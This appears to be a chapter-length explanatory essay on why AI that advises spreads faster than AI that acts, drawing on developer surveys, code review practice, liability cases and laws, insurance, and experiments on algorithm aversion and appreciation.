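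Developers are also more willing to use AI to write code than to run it for customers. In the 2025 survey, 29% had no plans to use AI for writing code, but 59% had none for committing and reviewing it (saving changes to the project and checking them), and 76% had none for deployment and monitoring (putting software into service and keeping it running). A year later, 67% of those developing with AI used it mainly to generate code in areas they knew, and only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. JetBrains found in January that at most 13% used AI across the whole process, including review and release.

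How easily a person can check the result may explain much of this. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions at work. A developer can test a function on a laptop in seconds, but a change to a live system may fail only once customers are using it.

Stack Overflow also reports that the share of people with some trust in AI rose from 31% to more than 87% in a year. Most of that rise came from a change in the question. In 2025 people chose between trusting and distrusting AI's accuracy, while in 2026 they could choose answers such as trusting it only for low-risk tasks.

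Its questions about concerns are a better guide to the trend. The share of respondents strongly concerned about agents' accuracy fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in April 2026, and the share strongly concerned about security and privacy fell from 56% to 44%. These declines are modest compared with the near doubling of use, so most new users seem to have adopted agents while still having doubts about them.

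### Review before merging

Software teams had a way to let a doubtful contributor work freely long before AI agents existed. Each developer edits a separate copy of the code, and a colleague reads the changes before they join the shared version. With an agent, it typically works like this:

1. The agent creates a branch, a separate copy of the project's code, and edits the files there.
2. It runs the project's automated tests on the branch and tries to fix whatever fails.
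3. It opens a pull request, a page that displays every line it proposes to add or remove.
4. A developer reads the changes, and either approves them or sends them back with comments.
5. Somebody merges the branch into the main version, from which the company builds the product its customers use.

A coding agent may work alone for hours, writing thousands of lines and running hundreds of commands, but its code is only a proposal until it is merged into the product. Customers notice nothing before then. So the agent acts alone inside its branch but needs approval to change the product. Many projects set GitHub to refuse any merge that lacks an approving review, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

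This arrangement largely explains why action spread so quickly in software. Companies that adopted coding agents could keep the checks they already used for their staff, and developers can usually undo a bad merge. Medicine has nothing comparable, because a surgical robot cannot work on a copy of the patient and have the result reviewed before it takes effect.

However, code review misses what an agent does outside the code it submits. An agent on a developer's own machine can delete files or send data elsewhere while it works, and a pull request won't show this in time to stop it. Most of Stack Overflow's respondents block unapproved system changes, which prevents some of these actions.

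Reviewers also have limited attention. Pull requests are larger and rarer than the permission prompts that Claude Code's users approve by habit, but if agents open ten a day, reviewers may start approving them by habit too.

### When there is too much code to read

If agents write code fast enough, nobody can read all of it. Suppose one engineer directs agents that rewrite a 500,000-line program in three months. Reviewing the new code at 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful reading, would take 1,250 hours. The engineer would work only about 500 hours in those three months, and would spend many of them directing the agents.

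The engineer would still approve the result, but would have to rely mostly on evidence other than reading the code. This suits a rewrite unusually well, because the old program defines what the new one should do. Engineers can run the old tests on the new code, or give both programs the same input and compare the outputs. A new feature has no earlier version to compare with, so somebody has to decide whether it does what its users need.

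## Liability: who pays when advice is wrong and when an action is wrong

A company that ships faulty code has to answer to its customers whether an employee or an agent wrote it. In medicine and driving, who pays can depend on whether the machine advised or acted, and many people think this is why AI that advises spreads faster. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm, and the argument from it runs as follows:

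1. Advice leaves a person between the machine and the harm.
2. Courts hold that person responsible.
3. The maker of an advisory system therefore risks little and can sell it early.
4. When a system acts, responsibility moves to its maker or operator, who waits until the risk is small enough to bear.

Each step is partly true. The fourth is the weakest, because a system can act and still leave a person to take the blame.

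### The argument in dollars

Suppose a medical AI makes an error in one case in 1,000, and an error that nobody corrects does $200,000 of harm. For an error rate $p$, harm $H$ and a share $c$ of errors that a person catches, the expected loss per case is

$$E = p(1-c)H.$$

If the system acts with nobody checking, the loss is $200 a case. If it advises and a doctor catches 60% of its errors, the loss is $80. The doctor's check is worth $120 a case, but how much of that the maker gains depends on who pays for harm:

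| Who pays | Maker's loss if it acts | Maker's loss if it advises | Clinic's loss if it acts | Clinic's loss if it advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker for actions, clinic for advice | $200 | $0 | $0 | $80 |
| Maker always | $200 | $80 | $0 | $0 |
| Clinic always | $0 | $0 | $200 | $80 |
| Maker for actions and a third of the loss from advice | $200 | $27 | $0 | $53 |

The argument is based on the first row, where the maker saves $200 by selling advice, although the doctor prevents only $120 of harm. The clinic pays for the remaining $80. In the second row, the maker's savings equal the harm the doctor prevents. In the third, the maker has no legal reason to prefer advice, but its customers do.

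Prices could offset some of this. A clinic that would otherwise bear $80 should be willing to pay up to $80 more for a system whose maker takes on the risk, so the net cost of moving from advice to action is $120 whether the law holds the clinic or the maker liable. The economist Ronald Coase made the general point in 1960. The bargain fails if the clinic can't judge the error rate, if a jury may add punitive damages, or if no insurer will quote a price.

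These figures also depend on doctors catching 60% of errors. If they caught only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, the loss from advice would be $173 a case and the doctor's check would be worth only $27. Under the first row, the maker would still save $200, so it would gain far more from the doctor taking the blame than from the doctor catching errors.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how blame for an accident can fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control, and so protect the technical system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by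 hand at high altitude, which they had rarely done.

A 2018 crash in Arizona fits the pattern imperfectly. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Investigators found that the car's software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification, and that Uber had disabled the car's factory emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at a phone.

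### Doctors who follow AI and doctors who overrule it

When AI only assists a clinician, most legal experts still hold the clinician responsible for the final decision, according to the review *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. It is less clear whether this makes doctors more or less willing to use the AI's advice.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, argued that liability makes doctors cautious about following AI advice. US malpractice law measures a doctor against the standard of care, roughly what a competent colleague would do. A doctor who gives standard treatment is fairly safe even if the AI correctly recommended something else, but one who follows the AI's advice to give unusual treatment risks liability if the patient is harmed. As MedTech Dive summarised the paper, doctors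 may have an incentive to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how potential jurors judge a doctor's decision to accept or reject AI advice. In March 2020 they recruited about 2,000 US adults, of whom 1,356 passed the checks. Each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system advised either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or an unusual one (4,500 mg), and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating means less risk of liability.

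Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with US adults, German adults and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts have no lay juries in these cases and rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
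|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In all four groups, doctors who accepted standard advice were judged more favorably than those who rejected it. When the advice was unusual, following it was no worse for the doctor than ignoring it, or only trivially different, so the people who would decide such cases gave little support to the fear that Price and colleagues described. Among US adults, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7 between the two experiments. Attitudes may have changed, but the questionnaire and the panel also changed.

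These ratings are of a short story, made without expert witnesses or jury deliberation. Hindsight may also explain part of the result. The patient was always harmed, so a doctor who rejected the advice turned out to have rejected good advice.

The experiment also can't show whether a doctor is legally safer without any AI, because every version included one. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues that made this comparison. More than 1,300 people judged lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and almost three quarters when the AI had found it.

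Based on these figures, if the AI catches a share $d$ of the bleeds that the radiologist misses, the patient's chance of winning after a miss is about $0.50 + 0.24d$. That exceeds the 56% chance without AI once $d$ is above a quarter, and any AI worth buying should catch more than that. AI should therefore make a radiologist more likely to lose a case over a missed bleed, but a radiologist who looks again when the AI flags a scan will miss fewer bleeds in the first place.

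Jurors were also more lenient toward the radiologist when told how often the AI's all-clear was wrong. In cases where both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third. A later mock trial by members of the same team, with nearly 300 jurors, found that how radiologists fit AI into their work also affects how liable they seem (Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*).

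Some doctors worry about liability when they use AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists were concerned about their legal position when they overruled the software. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports that, before an English hospital evaluation of AI for chest X-rays, radiologists named liability as their main legal and ethical worry. They soon became comfortable overruling the software and concluded that liability would be no more of a problem than before. In an article cited by *Augmentation or erosion?*, the lawyer and ethicist Daniel Sokol reported that the body that handles negligence claims for England's health service had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

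Unclear liability is a problem for AI that advises as well as AI that acts, because a doctor can be sued for following the software's advice or for ignoring it. But this has not stopped advisory software from spreading. Radiologists used computer-aided detection on most of Medicare's screening mammograms while carrying nearly all the legal risk themselves.

### Advice with nobody in between

The third step assumes that a professional stands between the software and the person it harms, but there is no such professional when a company's chatbot talks directly to customers.

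In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused the refund.

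Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. In February 2024 it found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812, including interest and fees.

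The chatbot only gave advice, since it changed nothing in the airline's systems and Moffatt made the purchase. A small-claims tribunal's decision isn't binding precedent, but this one fits the old principle that a company is generally responsible for what its staff tell customers. Air Canada, which had deployed the chatbot, had to pay, rather than the company that built it.

Chatbot makers have also faced claims. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury ruled on the claims.

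### A driver and a carmaker share the blame

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's partial automation system. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal (2026)). McGee admitted to being distracted and settled with the victims separately.

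In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Claims Journal (2026). Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that jurors thought the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Fortune (2025), and denied that its technology had anything to do with the crash.

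In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla's appeal is pending. In July a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the appeals court to vacate the verdict, arguing that carmakers should have no duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court, as an alternative, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, the limit they read in Florida law (凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site). That would reduce the total to about $170 million. Tesla has settled other cases, including one over another death in September (Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026)).

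The $243 million verdict was one of the first big losses for a maker of supervised automation. Tesla had already sold Autopilot for years when two California juries cleared the company in 2023 in cases involving the system. Tesla can afford the loss, which comes to about $120 for each of the roughly two million US cars it recalled in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers.

For a long time, carmakers faced little more liability for a system that acts than for one that advises, provided a driver was supposed to be watching. Liability jumps where supervision ends, one or two levels above the line between advising and acting. Adoption fits this pattern better than it fits a jump at that line. Systems that steer under supervision reached a third of new US cars within a few years, while Level 3, which lets the driver look away, has barely sold. But Level 3 is also harder to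 build, so liability doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Laws that draw the line

Some statutes make the difference between recommending and deciding explicit. In the United States, a law of December 2016 took certain clinical software out of the legal category of medical device, and so out of the FDA's hands. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from 29 January, sets out four conditions that the software must meet:

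- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians discuss, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

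The fourth condition turns the first step of the liability argument into a legal test. Having a person in the loop satisfies it only if that person can check the software's reasoning. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the test, because nobody has time to review it. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test can escape regulation, but it is regulated as a medical device if it predicts trouble within 24 hours.

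The FDA used to expect software to offer a list of options, but under its 2026 guidance it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency did not define "clinically appropriate" or address how AI products could meet the conditions. Chatbots that advise patients directly get no exemption.

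This rule probably helps advice spread by letting exempt software launch sooner, without FDA review. But it can't explain the spread of AI that reads scans, which fails the first condition and makes up most of the AI devices on the FDA's list. The rule also doesn't protect makers from lawsuits. If anything, it leaves them more exposed, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker, and exempt software doesn't get that protection.

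Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, but it generally has to let the person have a human reconsider the decision. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. A firm can avoid these rules by having a person make the final decision, which is a strong reason to sell or buy software as advice. Britain has since loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most solely automated decisions as long as safeguards are in place but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

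Britain has gone further with cars by moving responsibility away from the person in the driving seat. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving, and a named company is then responsible for how it drives. The person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for dangerous driving or speeding while the car is driving itself. If the car asks that person to take over, this immunity ends after a set period. Victims claim from the car's insurer, which can then recover the money from the manufacturer. The Act also makes it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could lead people to think the car drives itself. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether clear rules bring such cars to market sooner.

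### Laws that ignore it

The newest rules mostly don't distinguish between systems that advise and systems that act. The EU replaced its 1985 product liability law with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). Under it, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was not at fault, and software, including AI, now counts as a product. The manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply a security update (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026), and it cannot exclude this liability by contract. If the technology's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one.

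A correction to the directive clarified that it covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Anything sold earlier stays under the old law. EU countries must also pass their own laws, and by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026)). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December. A claimant there can't sue a company on the directive alone, because directives bind states, but judges must interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

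Two limits on the directive preserve part of the old difference. First, information does not count as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not defective for advising readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have printed minutes. Courts will have to decide whether bad advice from a chatbot is information, like the column, or a software malfunction. Second, the directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or harm to data that people use for work. If a coding agent deletes a company's database, the directive therefore does not apply, and who pays depends on the contract. Software contracts commonly cap what the supplier owes at about a year's fees, for agents and assistants alike. This is close to the third row of the table, in which the maker has no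 legal reason to hold action back, and it may be one reason coding agents spread so fast.

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system, including an agent, from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make them automatically liable, because they can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else shares the blame.

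### Does liability make companies wait?

Economists have tested the fourth step, a claim about behaviour, on other products. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) compared US manufacturers and found that moderate liability costs were associated with more research and development, and very high costs with less. Companies that expect to pay for accidents have a reason to invent safer products, unless the cost is so high that they would rather leave the market.

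In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Vitek sold jaw implants that failed, and went bankrupt. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of polymer for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but it and other suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) found that new patents for implants fell sharply compared with patents for other devices. A company that sells a general AI model for pennies per request is in a similar position if somebody builds a surgical tool on it.

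Their 2017 study of tort reform suggests the opposite. When US states limited doctors' and hospitals' malpractice liability, inventors filed fewer patents for medical devices, especially in specialties where patients sue most. Doctors who fear lawsuits buy technology that helps them avoid mistakes, so liability that falls on the user can create demand. None of these studies compares products that advise with products that act, and patents measure invention, not adoption.

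The fourth step fails in finance, which is a better test of it. US law limits a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, so the bank or the shop bears nearly all of it. Banks still let software decide early on, although the argument implies they should have hesitated, because software that declines suspicious payments costs them less than the fraud it stops. Whether liability delays or speeds up automation therefore depends on whether acting would add to or reduce the losses the operator must pay for.

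Accepting liability can also be a selling point. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive promised that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode, and Mercedes-Benz later took a similar position on its Level 3 system. Driverless taxi operators such as Waymo have no one to share the blame with. The maker of the LumineticsCore eye-screening software carries malpractice insurance for it, consistent with founder Michael Abràmoff's view that developers should be responsible for autonomous AI that clinicians use properly, and clinicians for AI that only assists them (*Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions*).

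Makers' promises to accept liability have had modest effects. Level 3 cars remain rare, and LumineticsCore reached few diabetics in its first five years, even though a doctor who used it took on less legal risk than one who relied on an assistive AI. For advice, Microsoft's 2023 promise to cover customers sued for copyright infringement over Copilot's output removed an obstacle for cautious companies, but Copilot was already growing fast. Such promises remove one reason to refuse a product, but they can't make up for a clinic's lack of a camera, a low fee for the exam or a limit on the roads where a car can drive itself.

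### What insurers will cover

Liability slows a product less if somebody will insure it. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many US insurers use, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. The *Financial Times* had reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were seeking regulators' permission to offer their own exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time. These clauses apply whether the AI advises or acts, so a company with a chatbot may lose cover as easily as one with an agent. In Germany, brokers have been warned that existing business policies may not match the new product liability law (*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026)).

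Insurers fear many claims at once more than a single large one. The medical AI from the earlier example, acting by itself in 100,000 cases a year, makes about 100 errors, which cost $20 million. If the errors are independent, the total will rarely differ from that by more than a few million dollars, so an insurer can price it. If instead all the harm comes from one faulty update that has a 1% chance of happening in any year and injures 10,000 patients, the average is still $20 million a year, but the bad year costs $2 billion. If doctors caught 60% of the errors, that year would cost $800 million, shared among thousands of separate malpractice policies. Advice is easier to insure partly because many people judge it separately and many insurers share the losses from a single fault.

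Specialist insurance for AI does exist. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when a model does worse than it did in an initial assessment. The policy would not cover mistakes made at the expected rate, so if an airline's chatbot misquoted a fare rule as often as its tests predicted, the airline would have to pay. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tests AI agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for those that pass.

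The most favourable insurance terms are in driving, where AI does act. In a study with Waymo, the reinsurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million driverless miles than for human drivers. In January 2026 the US insurer Lemonade began charging Tesla owners in Arizona about half as much per mile while the car's supervised self-driving system is on. Insurers could offer such terms because they had data from millions of miles of the same task, and a century of claims from human drivers for comparison. Agents that answer customers or run code have no such record, and a new model can make last year's claims a poor guide to next year's.

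## Trust: when people accept a machine's advice but not its action

Insurers price a risk from years of past claims, but most people deciding whether to hand a task to a machine have no such record, so they go by how much they trust it. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will do its job when something is at stake. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the system's advice or leaving an automatic brake switched on. A system is trustworthy if it works well enough to deserve trust.

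People's willingness to use a system doesn't always match how well it works. Radiologists used mammography software for years although it didn't help them find more cancers. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, yet most American drivers say they are afraid to ride in a driverless car. Developers nearly doubled their use of agents within a year, though many of their doubts remained.

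### Two systems with the same error rate

Suppose two systems make the same decisions from the same data and are wrong 5% of the time, but one recommends and the other acts. If people always follow the recommendations, the results are identical. Accuracy is therefore a reason to prefer the system that recommends only if people sometimes overrule it and correct more errors than they introduce.

As in the liability example, let $p$ be the error rate and $c$ the share of errors that a person catches. Let $f$ be the share of right outputs that the person overrules by mistake. Assume that overruling a wrong output fixes it, and that overruling a right one creates an equally costly error. The advisory system then ends up wrong at a rate of

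$$p(1-c) + (1-p)f,$$

which is lower than $p$ only if

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If a system is wrong 5% of the time, a person who can overrule it will reduce errors only if they are more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one. That threshold is 4 times at a 20% error rate and 99 times at 1%. A more accurate system is therefore harder for a person to improve on, unless the person has information the system lacks, such as that a patient has stopped taking a medicine.

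There are other good reasons to prefer the advisory system. Some errors do more harm than others, so keeping a person in charge of the decision may be worthwhile if they prevent one catastrophe, even if they add several small mistakes. The estimated error rate may also be wrong or out of date, and watching the system advise is a low-risk way to check it, which is the reasoning behind Utah's staged prescribing pilots.

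Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, list several sources of the preference for human judgement, including a desire for agency, a moral or emotional reaction against judgement by algorithm, and a belief that experts know things an algorithm can't. Better performance could eventually refute that belief, but the first two have little to do with accuracy and could persist even if the machine were perfect.

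### After people see a mistake

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it errs less than a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the effect in *Algorithm Aversion* and tested it in five studies with about 2,400 participants.

In the first study, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted how well real MBA students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. First, one group made 15 practice predictions and saw how they had done, one saw the model's results, one did both, and one did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would decide their bonus for all of the next ten students, at a dollar for each close prediction.

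The model predicted the students' real results better than the participants did, with a correlation of 0.53 against 0.16. But people who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing their own results lowered people's confidence in themselves only from 2.70 to 2.47, a drop that could be due to chance.

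Across the five studies, people who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. The same happened when the alternative was a stranger's predictions. It also happened in a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

In the 2015 paper *Algorithm Aversion*, most participants who had seen no results chose the model, though researchers often cite the paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. People were willing to hand over the whole decision to a machine until they saw it fail. The paper acknowledges that people would accept a model that was accurate enough, and a later series of experiments, *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, found that the aversion disappears as the errors people see get smaller.

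### A little control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, then looked for a way to make people accept an imperfect model. Participants predicted school students' rank on a maths test, on a scale of 100, knowing that the model was off by 17.5 points on average. Some could only accept or reject its predictions, while others could change them within limits.

| What people could change if they chose the model | Chose it, lab study (288 people) | Chose it, online study (816 people) |
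|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Half the predictions, by any amount | 73% | – |
| Every prediction, by up to 10 points | 76% | 71% |
| Every prediction, by up to 5 points | – | 71% |
| Every prediction, by up to 2 points | – | 68% |

Letting people change a model's predictions by up to two points raised acceptance by 21 percentage points, even though a two-point change makes almost no difference to a model that misses by 17.5. People moved the predictions by only 1.33 points on average. They also earned more than people who couldn't change anything, because more of them used the model.

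People seem to want some control over a system but care much less about how much. This helps designers who want people to use an accurate system, but a token veto could make people just as willing to accept a poor one. An approval button that users press by habit may work in much the same way.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found that people preferred a model they could adjust. Showing them how the model reached its predictions had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion to algorithms and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions.

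### When people prefer the machine's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite of algorithm aversion. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound from his actual weight. Half read that it came from other people and half that it came from an algorithm.

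The measure was the weight people gave to the advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{advice} - \text{first guess}}.$$

Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved toward advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely. When people estimated a weight, the average was 0.45 for an algorithm's advice and 0.30 for other people's. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds would move to about 156 on the algorithm's advice and 154 on other people's. The algorithm's advice also had more influence when people predicted the chart position of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether two strangers would like each other (0.38 against 0.26). The 119 researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the last result expected people to prefer the human advice.

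The effect weakened when people chose between an algorithm's judgement and their own. It also weakened among national security professionals, who gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Firms often introduce AI under these conditions, since the buyer or user is usually an expert whose own judgement the system would replace.

Even when the advice came from an algorithm, people on average moved at most about halfway towards it. They liked the machine as an adviser but kept the decision for themselves. The two sets of experiments differ in more than whether the algorithm advised or decided. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the algorithm's mistakes, and Logg and colleagues did not. We therefore can't conclude from these experiments that people appreciate algorithms that advise and reject algorithms that decide.

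Patients' reactions to medical AI better fit the idea that people accept a machine's advice but not its action. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered students a free assessment of their stress levels. About 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis and 26% when a computer would, although the students read that both were equally accurate. In other experiments, people would pay less for care from AI and were less sensitive to differences in quality between providers when one was automated. The main reason was a fear that a machine would overlook what was unique about them. The researchers found that this resistance disappeared when AI only supported a human's decision.

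Critics who reanalysed the data in 2020 pointed out that people preferred the human only when the two performed equally well, and clearly preferred the AI when it had the better record. Longoni and colleagues replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020) that they had never claimed otherwise, since resistance is one consideration that people weigh against others. On that reading, a big enough gain in accuracy can outweigh distrust.

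### Advising against performing

Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2020), in *Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms*, reviewed 84 experiments and identified an algorithm's agency as one factor in whether people turn against it. Later researchers adopted their distinction between advisory algorithms, which recommend, and performative ones, which carry out the task. In a 2024 paper, *An Integrative Perspective on Algorithm Aversion and Appreciation in Decision-Making*, Jussupow and colleagues note that people reject decisions by algorithms more often than decisions by humans, yet many prefer an algorithm's advice to a human's.

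The largest test of this distinction is *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a meta-analysis of 287 experimental effects from 61 articles, covering 119,358 people. Each effect compares people's acceptance of AI with their acceptance of a human in the same role. On average, acceptance of AI was 0.15 standard deviations lower. Other things being equal, acceptance relative to humans was 0.335 standard deviations lower for AI that performs tasks than for AI that advises.

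Several other factors had effects about as strong. Acceptance was 0.475 higher when people thought the AI more capable than humans at the task, more than enough to offset the penalty for performing. It was lower in moral matters, and lower when researchers measured what people did instead of what they thought. The amount of human involvement made no detectable difference, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments on adjustable models. Li and colleagues mostly compare different studies of different tasks, so some of the gap between advising and performing may come from differences between the tasks.

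Acceptance also rose by 0.02 a year. If that trend continued, AI that acts would take about 17 years to become as accepted as advisory AI is now, but the trend is so uncertain that it could take nine years or more than a century. Acceptance in experiments is also a weak guide to how fast products spread. Coding agents caught up with coding assistants in about 28 months, and drivers silence warnings while leaving automatic brakes on.

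*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) found a similar overall gap of 0.21 across 440 effects, but the gap was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic experiments. People most resisted robots and AI in transport and public safety, so the products they resist most tend to act in the physical world.

A third meta-analysis, by Jackson Lu of MIT and colleagues, explains the pattern without reference to action. AI had an advantage of 0.27 where people thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and a disadvantage of 0.50 elsewhere. In the study's two main examples, according to the National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025), people turn to AI to forecast share prices but prefer a doctor to diagnose skin cancer. The three analyses probably share many experiments, so they aren't three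 independent confirmations.

People don't always welcome advice from AI, either. Another meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, separates people who only judge a piece of advice from people who have to decide whether to follow it. Those who had to decide strongly preferred human advice.

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025), the experiment closest to the two imaginary systems, participants played competing firms that could use a pricing algorithm. In one version the algorithm recommended a price that they could override, and in the other it set the price. Between 45% and 86% adopted it, depending on the version and the stage of the experiment. Adoption fell in both versions as the games went on, but was consistently higher when the algorithm only recommended. Participants therefore preferred advice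 even when only money was at stake, though at least 45% still let the algorithm set the price.

Preferring advice to action may leave people worse off. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants bargained with each other, helped by AI that advised them, coached them or negotiated for them. They liked the adviser best but made the largest gains when the AI negotiated for them.

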